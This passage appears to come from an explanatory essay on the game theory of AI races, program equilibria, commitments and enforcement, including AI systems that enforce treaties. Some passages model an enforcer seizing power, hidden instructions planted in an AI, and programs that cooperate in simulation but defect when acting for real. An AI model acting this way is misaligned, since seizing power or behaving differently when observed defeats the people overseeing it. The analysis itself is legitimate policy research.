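Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and that π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100. A state then prefers leading to following if V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If D rises to 500, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 137.5, so the greater danger doesn't deter deployment and only widens the range of V in which it is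 a mistake.

A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of a safe outcome at 80 per cent for its own system and 70 per cent for its rival's, then going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10. This equals the loss from deploying in the example, so the state will deploy for any positive V. In this case, a larger D makes the state deploy sooner.

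All this follows from assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Each state therefore compares losing 6 with losing 20, and does not consider the 0 it would get if both waited. Monitoring could make it possible for both to wait. Tan argues that if verification showed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading state could safely wait until deployment was worthwhile. Near the end of the race, however, the same monitoring could lead a state that saw its rival about to succeed to deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. Tan makes these points about monitoring in words and does not derive them from the equations.

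Changing the payoffs would also help. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the benefit would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment was good for the two states together. Making the leader liable for twice D if it deployed unsafely would do the same, though Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money. Either arrangement would need someone to enforce it.

### Why a pause might be in a state's own interest

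A second model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, but there is no such risk if it wins after pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm to each state if control is lost. The model also includes the size of the leader's head start and σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a state with even a small head start is very likely to win.

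Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent. But if C is 2, the danger reduces the value of racing against a pausing rival to about 0.45. Pausing is worth 0.5, so a mutual pause is stable. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.13 and pausing about −0.06, so a mutual race is also stable.

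Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. In "Preemption", C is low enough that only a mutual race is stable. In "Safe Harmony", C is high enough that each state pauses regardless of what the other does. In "Subversion", the remaining case, the leader pauses and the laggard races. For two states that are level, their formulas give the following thresholds.

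| | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues mention work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that questions whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. If it would not, that would favour a pause and also weaken the case for MAIM, since A would have less to fear from B's success.

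The size of the catastrophe matters in this model but not in Tan's basic one, because here pausing reduces the risk. If a state pauses and still wins, or if both states pause, there is no risk of catastrophe. In Tan's model, the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, is closer to the moratorium model. It finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND report covers states that have not yet begun to race. A state deciding whether to pause therefore needs to know whether its rival would use the time to make its own system safer or to deploy first.

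The moratorium model makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, a pause slows a state down and makes its system safe, but one of the two states still wins the race to superintelligence. A ban that lasted for decades would also postpone the benefits of superintelligence, and the model doesn't account for that delay. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks the pause.

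Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are raising their estimates of the cost C. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above the thresholds in the table.

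### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Verifying that a rival has paused is different from knowing how far it has got. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely, because the competitors then spend less on safety. Roussel and colleagues describe this result and suggest that, similarly, a moratorium in their own model would be stable in more cases if states were less sure who was ahead, but they leave this for later work.

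A simple extension of their formulas supports the idea. Suppose that W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, and that one state has a lead of 0.2, which would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused. If each state thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, each pauses whatever the other does, and there is no risk of catastrophe. If they find out who is ahead, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The chance of catastrophe rises to almost 6 per cent.

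Learning that the race is close can be worse than not knowing who is ahead. If C is 1, two states that know they are level will both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If they knew that one of them led by 0.2, but not which, they could sustain a mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the competitors are almost level. They cite Armstrong and colleagues for the same point, along with *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

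Information lowers the risk if it corrects a false belief that the race is close. Suppose C is again 1 and both states think they are level, but one leads by 0.4. Both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If they learn the truth, the leader can pause with little risk of losing. The laggard still races but has only an 8 per cent chance of winning, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 per cent.

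The safest monitoring system for a pause might therefore report whether a state had resumed development but not how advanced its systems were. Each state could then pause only as long as the other did, and neither would learn that it was far enough behind to gain by racing.

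## Actors that can read each other's decision procedures

Perfect monitoring of a paused AI project shows that it is idle today, but not whether its owner will restart it tomorrow. Two states could remove that doubt if each let a computer program make the decision and let the other read the program before it ran. Each would then know what the other would do in every situation the program covers, and how that program would have responded to a different one.

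Game theorists model actors that can read each other's decision procedures with a program game, or open-source game. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that inspecting code allows credible commitments, which players in an ordinary one-off game cannot make.

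### A program that trusts only its copies

In the earlier arms game, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both arm, and a state that arms alone gets 5 while its rival gets 0. If the states play only once, both arm. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that they can sustain restraint even in a single round if each submits a short program that can read the other's. The program compares the other side's text with its own, shows restraint if the two are identical, and arms if they differ. If both states submit it, each gets 3. A state that submits anything else faces a rival that arms, so it gets at most 1. Unlike restraint in the repeated game, which required δ to be at least 0.5, this restraint doesn't depend on future rounds, because the rival punishes a violation in the same round.

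*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) records that other researchers had found this program earlier. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Under this theorem, programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents determined to hurt it. Two programs could therefore enforce the lopsided arrangement from the repeated game, in which A arms half the time and B never does. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, since a state can do no better than arm against a program that always arms.

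The copy-matching program is fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of it will not cooperate. One extra comment in the code would be enough to prevent cooperation, so rival governments would have to agree on the text down to the last character.

Reading a program also helps only if the program is binding. If B could replace its program after A had read it, B would arm and get a payoff of 5. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list this problem among the difficulties with program equilibrium, along with code that the other side cannot fully inspect.

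### Restraint by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. The simplest one searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will show restraint towards it. If it finds one, it shows restraint. Otherwise, it arms.

Two of these programs both show restraint when they face each other, even though each has to prove something about the other's search before its own can succeed. Let S be the statement that both show restraint. If there were a proof of S, each program would find it. The proof would establish that the other program shows restraint, so each would show restraint itself, and S would be true. The formal system in which the programs search can carry out this argument, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. According to a theorem of the logician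 Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result still holds if each program checks every proof up to a sufficiently large length. If the formal system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit such a program either, because it never shows restraint towards a rival that arms.

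Cooper and colleagues warn that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. They prefer programs that run the other program and see what it does. Simple mutual simulation never ends, since A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that shows restraint without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. At ε = 0.05, two such programs go through an average of 19 nested simulations before one shows restraint without simulating, and every program up the chain then copies it. A state that always arms against this program gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have had.

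This works only if a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated. A program that could tell might show restraint in the simulation and then arm in the real decision. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) therefore hide from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations.

With three players, the simulations multiply because each one starts two more. A program could simulate one rival chosen at random, but this brings back the problem of attribution. If A simulates B and sees it arm, A cannot tell whether B broke the agreement or was punishing C for breaking it. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which makes their simulations stop together. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than it could secure alone. Without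 shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

### Binding rules that refer to each other

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes one actor's action depend on the rule another actor has adopted. A program is one example, and a law could be another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of countries whose climate bills take effect depending on the terms of other countries' bills.

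The condition is essential because if A binds itself to restraint unconditionally in the arms game, B arms. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Conditions that refer to actions can be ambiguous or contradictory, however. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates this with two people planning a holiday, and the same problems arise in disarmament. If A and B each promise to disarm exactly when the other does, they can keep their promises either by both disarming or by both staying armed. If B instead promises to disarm exactly when A does not, no outcome is consistent with both promises. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) avoided these problems by making each side's rule respond to the other side's rule instead of its action.

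They proved a folk theorem for such rules, and Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies it to war. If the players know all the payoffs and can use a shared lottery, conditional commitments can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off.

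This would solve the first-strike problem in the earlier example, where A would strike if it got less than 0.65 of the prize and B would strike if A got more than 0.60. Suppose each side adopts a rule to attack its rival unless the rival has the same rule. A side that rejects the rule can no longer strike by surprise, so it can expect only the result of an ordinary war, which is 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 will therefore hold. A rising state could similarly bind itself to keep accepting 30 per cent of a prize after it had grown strong enough to demand more. Its declining rival would then have no reason to attack first.

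Like other folk theorems, this one does not determine which of many outcomes the players will reach. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also objects that players have to reveal their strategies or code, which may be impractical.

### Seeing part of the rule

Rivals are more likely to see hints of each other's plans than to read each other's complete programs. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players translucent if a player's decision to change its strategy may leak to the others, who can then respond. Suppose a state that decides to arm has a chance α of giving itself away before it acts, and that its rival then arms too. Arming has an expected payoff of 5(1 − α) + α, while restraint yields 3, so the state shows restraint if α is at least 0.5. An 11 per cent chance of detection was enough in the repeated game at δ = 0.9, but the threshold is higher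 here because a violator risks only one round's payoff.

Oesterheld and colleagues studied an even cruder signal in 2023, in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. In a simplified version, both programs receive the same report, "similar" or "different", which is right with probability a. One possible program shows restraint after "similar" and arms after "different". A state that submits this program against a copy of it expects a payoff of 3a + (1 − a), while a state that instead faces it with a program that always arms expects 5(1 − a) + a. The first state does at least as well as the second if a is at least two thirds. But the measure has to detect the differences that matter, and a program that matched its rival in every respect except that it always armed might still count as similar.

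*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that giving programs more information about each other increased the cooperation they could sustain in equilibrium.

Information may also take effort to obtain. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before acting. They found that simulation can help both players if the only obstacle to cooperation is mistrust of the simulated player, but harms both in some other games.

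If A is considering a deal that B might break, the obstacle is mistrust. If A declines, both get 0. If A signs and B keeps the deal, each gets 2, and if B cheats, B gets 4 and A loses 4. Without simulation, B would cheat, so A declines. If A can run B's program first, at a reduction of 0.4 in its own payoff, then in one equilibrium A does so half the time and B cheats 10 per cent of the time. On average A gets 1.4 and B gets 2. As in the inspection game, the cheating rate equals the reduction in payoff from checking divided by the loss that checking prevents. Declining every deal is still an equilibrium, since A has no reason to simulate B if it expects B to cheat.

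A second example shows the harm. Suppose B can join a project worth 1 to each side, but to join it must expose a weak point at one of two sites, which it chooses. Attacking the exposed site would give A 2 and B −3, while attacking the other site would give A −4. If A has to guess, an attack is worth −1 to it on average, so A leaves B alone. If A can simulate B's choice with almost no effort, it will attack the exposed site. B therefore stays out of the project, and both get 0.

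### Revealing strength but not the secret weapon

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a similar weak point to explain why a state might go to war when it could have proved its strength. In a version with invented figures, state A would win a war against state B over a territory worth 1 with probability 0.8 if B's army is weak and 0.4 if it is strong. War costs each side 0.1, and A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is strong. B will accept a demand of up to 0.5 if it is strong and up to 0.9 if it is weak. A demands 0.9 because it can expect 0.78 by doing so, even with the risk of war, compared with 0.5 from the largest demand that B would certainly accept. If B is strong, it fights.

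Players who can prove what they know often end up revealing all of it. The strongest player discloses its strength, the next strongest follows to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and eventually silence is taken as an admission of weakness. That doesn't happen here, because inspectors who measured B's army would also discover which of two sites was its weak point. A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.4 if A attacked that site, but A would lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong one, so it would not attack on a guess. A strong B can expect 0.5 if it keeps its secrets and fights. If it admitted inspectors, the attack would leave it with only 0.3, even if A had conceded 0.7 of the territory, the most A would give up to avoid a war.

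DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional too. Under B's rule, B reveals its information only if A's rule binds A to an agreed settlement, which includes leaving the weak point alone. If A's rule is any different, B reveals nothing and punishes A. They prove that such rules can sustain any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least what it could expect while the others punished it. Weak players cannot spoil the deal by claiming to be strong, since a player can disclose only what is true.

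The settlement could be a lottery that each side wins with the probability that it would have won the war. In Clifton's example, the two sides hold such a lottery after one discloses its military strength and a secret military technology, on condition that the other doesn't use what it learns about the technology. In the earlier example of A and B, a strong B would win the territory with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Each side's expected payoff would be 0.1 higher than in a war, because it avoids the 0.1 loss from fighting.

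A might still reject this lottery. Before it knows how strong B is, it can expect 0.72 from the lottery and 0.78 from its original demand. It would do better to hold out for a rule that gave it 0.9 against a weak B and 0.45 against a strong one. That rule would give A an expected 0.81 and also avoid war.

The odds can also reveal the secret. If A thought it had a 90% chance of winning and learns that the true chance is 50%, it knows that B has something A overlooked, and may start looking for a defence. Both sides therefore need to commit to the lottery before they learn the odds.

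DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could keep everything else hidden by placing copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the agreed results to the originals. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent's rule kept private, the box would delete its contents. Schlegel and Sun propose something similar, a commitment to forget. Each side's general would inspect all of the other side's weapons, negotiate a settlement, and then lose the memory of what he had seen. Human generals would need an imaginary pill for this, but software could run on secure hardware that erased what the software had learned.

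Schlegel and Sun also mention the Battle of the Champions, in which two Greek states each sent 300 soldiers to fight in place of their armies. According to Herodotus, both sides claimed victory and the armies fought anyway. As with Powell's coin toss for a throne, nothing bound the loser to accept the result.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Such systems might be much better than governments at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. Clifton gives several reasons they could still end up in damaging conflicts.

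Competition might leave developers too little time to make their systems transparent. A developer that spends six months redesigning its system so that rivals can read it may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose transparency would remove a 10 per cent risk of a war in which the developer would lose half of what it has at stake. Transparency would then save it 5 per cent of those stakes on average, so the developer would reject it if it expected to lose more than that from the delay. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could examine a rival's code or design a more transparent successor.

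Some of the obstacles might be permanent. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of the agent's behavior in many situations. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that even simpler neural networks trained by different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated.

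An agent also has to show that the code it has disclosed controls its behaviour. Suppose A thinks that B's program controls B's forces with probability s, and that otherwise B will arm regardless of what A does. Submitting the copy-matching program gives A an expected payoff of 3s, and submitting one that always arms gives 1, so s must be at least one third for A to choose copy-matching. If being caught unarmed gave A −10 instead of 0, s would have to be at least about 85 per cent. Secure hardware can prove which program is running inside it, but not that the program controls the missiles. Schlegel and Sun also note that researchers have attacked such hardware through its timing and patterns of memory access.

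Partial progress could make things worse. Clifton points out that if actors could make more credible commitments, they might be encouraged to commit to carrying out threats, which would increase the losses whenever a threat failed. Some agents might also have less to lose from conflict because they wanted to hurt their rivals. In the first bargaining example, A would settle for any share above 0.50. If A valued each unit that B lost as half a unit gained for itself, it would insist on at least 0.58, and the bargaining range would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.17. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would have nothing to lose from conflict, but a weaker desire to hurt rivals would still make every other obstacle harder to overcome.

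### Incompatible commitments

Even completely transparent agents that could bind themselves to anything might make incompatible commitments. The standard model is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and each commits either to insisting on most of it or to yielding. If both insist, they fight. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

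| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better to insist if it thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to insist. If each state thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to yield, insisting is worth 2.1 and yielding 1.7. Both therefore insist and they fight, even though neither has hidden its strength and both may be able to keep a promise.

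The states have to write their programs before the programs can read each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a flexible program that insists unless the other program is stubborn, meaning that it always insists, in which case the flexible program yields. Two flexible programs clash because neither is stubborn, so both insist. Suppose A expects B to submit the flexible program 70 per cent of the time and a stubborn one otherwise. Submitting a stubborn program is then worth 2.1 to A, and submitting a flexible one is worth 0.3. If B has the same expectations about A, both submit stubborn programs and they fight. Two copies of a more accommodating program could avoid a clash, but the more often A expected B to submit such a program, the more A would gain by submitting a stubborn one.

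A state that visibly commits first can force its rival to choose between yielding and fighting. This gives states a reason to commit early, when they know least about each other, a problem known as commitment races.

### Making a clash less destructive

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed limiting the damage with a safe Pareto improvement. This changes both sides' programs so that neither side does worse, whatever the original programs would have done, and at least one side does better in at least one case. For example, if the original programs would go to war, the new ones could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. In the first bargaining example, this would raise A's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.60 and B's from 0.25 to 0.40.

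DiGiovanni and colleagues build these improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default program and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. It checks whether the other side's program can also renegotiate, then works out what the two defaults would do. If the result is inefficient and both lists name the same replacement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Suppose the states in the game of Chicken could place the territory under international control, which would be worth 1 to each. If both states used stubborn programs with this replacement on their lists, each would get 1 instead of 0.

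The replacement does not have to be the fairest one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the example. Every efficient deal would give the player at least this much, so accepting that payoff as a fallback does not weaken its bargaining position. The players are therefore guaranteed 1 each without agreeing on a particular improvement in advance, but no more, because they may still disagree about how to divide the rest.

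The assumptions are demanding. Both sides must take part, read each other's code exactly, and be able to verify that it follows the renegotiation template. Each must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible if that willingness changes nothing else. The assumption would fail if a rival took the willingness as a sign of weakness and demanded more.

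Clifton mentions two related safeguards. Agents could agree on a series of fallback procedures, each applying if their commitments under the previous one clashed. An AI system could also have a surrogate goal, which would make it take a threat of something harmless as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. An opponent could then threaten the harmless thing instead, and carrying out that threat would do little damage.

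The improvement is safe only compared with what the same default programs would have done without it, and a safeguard may change which defaults the players choose. Suppose each state in the game of Chicken thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will insist. Without the safeguard, yielding is worth 1.4 and insisting is worth 1.2, so both yield and get 2 each. If the safeguard makes a clash lead to international control instead of war, insisting is worth 1.8, so both insist and get 1 each.

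## A common enforcer and binding guarantees

Two states that can read each other's programs are safe only if neither can later override its own. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) made a more general version of this point. He argued that in the "true game" players can also break the rules, so somebody has to make breaking them less attractive than obeying them. Some economists hold that an equilibrium enforces itself, because no player gains by being the only one to leave it, but Hurwicz replied that this argument covers only the strategies the rules allow.

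A common enforcer is a body or system with the power to detect and punish violations by all parties to an agreement.

### A penalty that makes restraint the best choice

In the one-off arms game, arming raises a state's payoff from 3 to 5 if its rival shows restraint and from 0 to 1 if its rival arms. If an enforcer detects arming with probability h and imposes a penalty F, the expected payoff from arming falls to 5 − hF against a restrained rival and 1 − hF against an armed one. Restraint is better in both cases if hF is above 2. At h = 0.95, F must exceed 2/0.95, or about 2.1. With F = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

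| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2.15 |
| A arms | 2.15, 0 | −1.85, −1.85 |

Restraint is now dominant, meaning it is each state's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has to be patient or trust the other. Mutual arming, which was always an equilibrium in the repeated game, is no longer one.

A weak enforcer can turn the conflict into a game of Chicken. If F is only 1.5, arming gains a state about 3.6 when its rival holds back and loses it 0.4 when its rival arms, so each state wants to arm only if the other doesn't.

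The enforcer must also be able to punish many violators at once. If ten states armed at the same time and the enforcer could punish only one, chosen at random, each would face an average penalty of less than 0.3 even at F = 3. Hurwicz did not require that obeying the rules be each player's best choice whatever the others do, because a law-abiding player may have little reason to obey when everyone else is cheating.

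An enforcer that can undo violations as well as punish them needs much smaller penalties. If a state caught arming ends up with 3 − F instead of 5 − F, the penalty F has to exceed only about 0.11.

An enforcer can also solve the commitment problems that lead to war. In the earlier first-strike example, where no split satisfied both sides, a penalty of 0.03 for striking first, imposed 95 per cent of the time, would make a narrow range of peaceful splits possible. The power-shift example would require a much larger penalty. After growing stronger, B could gain 3 by breaking the deal that gave A 70 per cent of the prize, so the penalty would have to exceed about 3.2, and the enforcer would have to be able to impose it when B is strongest.

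### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Penalties do not deter people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if such people could easily cause mass destruction, for example if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world became much better governed. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

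He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would still succeed.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might stop nearly all of them. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI would interpret the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that the system could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 figure is a level at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost today.

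False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 100,000 each day, and ten plotters were active. Officers would receive about 80,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 8,000 would be genuine. The system would therefore need either extremely accurate software or a second check that did not treat everyone flagged as a criminal.

Domestic surveillance would do less to prevent war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people, so better social control might make wars worse. He argues that preventing war when states have strong incentives to strike first would require effective global governance. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

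He acknowledges serious dangers. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and people who knew that everything they said was on record might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might also be no other country left to show a better way. A 0.5 per cent annual risk of capture would add up to about 39 per cent over a century, and a 1 per cent annual risk of devastation to about 63 per cent, but nobody knows either risk well enough to settle the question by comparing them.

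Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific threat to appear, because building such a system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to act. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he accepts that this would make it easier for a future government to turn it on its citizens. He also mentions more limited measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

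A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that critics often misread Nick Bostrom as simply calling for mass surveillance. According to the commenter, Bostrom claims it would be necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom's case is conditional, but the condition is broader. He argues that the world would need constant global surveillance to have a general ability to cope with any technology that gave individuals the power of mass destruction.

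### AI systems that enforce a treaty

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could provide a lasting enforcer. States that disagreed but were willing to compromise could jointly design AI systems to uphold the compromise, and give them the military power to do so. In the power-shift example, these systems would hold B to its 30 per cent share after B had grown stronger.

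A written treaty can become ambiguous as circumstances change. With AGI, the parties could preserve an entire AI mind that understood what they had meant and could judge new cases. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect its data from corruption and accidents.

A working AI system might still change its goals as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original whenever a difficult case arises, or having many copies vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if all the copies shared a flaw, voting would not correct it.

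Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. It would watch others closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. This would require extraordinary reliability, since an institution with a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years could have only about a one-in-100-million chance of failing each year.

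They are more confident that it could preserve information and defend itself than that its goals would stay the same, and they don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers will learn how to give AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

A peace treaty might need an enforcer that lasts only a few decades, rather than a million years, to get two states through a power shift. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start out stable for that long and become more stable over time. They also warn that a stable institution could preserve badly chosen values, and suggest that it might remain open to a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. But if B could use its new strength to win a vote for a larger share, A would foresee this and might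 still choose to fight before the shift.

### Who restrains the enforcer

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought the problem was less hopeless than it sounds, since societies do enforce many of their rules. Some enforcement needs no guards, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Honest people with enough power or standing, whom he called "intervenors", can also restrain corrupt officials. He thought elections could help even without such people.

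Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews this theory and suggests an alternative that allows for focal points, which are outcomes people choose because they expect others to choose them too. Guards might then restrain one another in a circle, with no guard at the top. Each would do its duty because it expected the others to punish it if it didn't. The same circle could sustain corruption if everyone expected it.

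An enforcer that cares only about its own payoff must do better by keeping its role than by trying to seize power. Suppose the role is worth R per period. An attempt to seize power succeeds with probability s and is then worth T per period. If it fails, the enforcer loses L once and gets nothing afterwards. It prefers to keep its role if

R ≥ sT − (1 − δ)(1 − s)L.

With R = 2, T = 10, L = 20 and δ = 0.9, the enforcer stays loyal if its chance of success, s, is at most about 33 per cent. At δ = 0.99, this threshold falls to about 22 per cent. A more patient enforcer is harder to restrain because it gives more weight to power it could keep indefinitely, relative to a single punishment. For an extremely patient enforcer, the threshold is close to R/T, which is 20 per cent here.

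The enforcer must therefore be strong enough to punish any one member but too weak to defeat all of them together. Suppose each member has a strength of 1 and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. For s to stay at or below one third, the enforcer's strength must be at most half the members' combined strength. With ten members, the enforcer can have a strength of up to 5, which gives it an 83 per cent chance of defeating a single violator. With two members, its strength can be at most 1, and its chance falls to 50 per cent. If it can impose penalties only by winning, the penalty in the arms game must exceed about 2.5 with ten members and 4.2 with two. Two dominant powers are therefore harder to police than ten equal ones, unless the complying member helps the enforcer.

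This calculation assumes that all the members would resist a takeover. A superintelligent police force might see them organising and stop half of them before they could act. In the ten-member case, its chance of success would then rise from 33 to 50 per cent. The surveillance that made it a good enforcer would therefore also make it harder to restrain.

The members can also control the enforcer by threatening to stop paying it. If the role is worth 2 per period and δ is 0.9, the enforcer would lose 18 if its pay stopped from the next period onwards, so it would spend up to 18 on punishing a violator. But if the members also responded to every violation by ending cooperation among themselves, they might have less to pay it with. If the role were then worth only 0.5 per period, the enforcer would spend no more than 4.5. The members therefore do better to let an effective enforcer punish violators,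 and to end cooperation only if it neglects or abuses its role. If the enforcer is weak, they may have to punish violators themselves.

An AI enforcer might have no desire for power, in which case T would be zero and the condition would hold easily. The danger would then come from anyone who could change its goals or had planted hidden instructions in its code.

### Who can switch it off

Several states could each keep the ability to shut the enforcer down. Some proposals for AI would place most of the world's advanced computing in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, while letting every member monitor dangerous work there and halt it. This protects members from an organisation that turns against them, but it also lets any member disable one that is working properly.

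Suppose five states hold shutdown switches for the enforcer. If a hostile group captures the enforcer, each state has a 70 per cent chance of trying to shut it down in time. Each also has a 2 per cent chance per year of trying to shut down an enforcer that is working properly, by mistake or to escape its rules. If the states act independently, the chance of each kind of shutdown depends on how many states must agree.

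| States needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a captured enforcer | Yearly chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Any three | 84% | Less than 0.01% |
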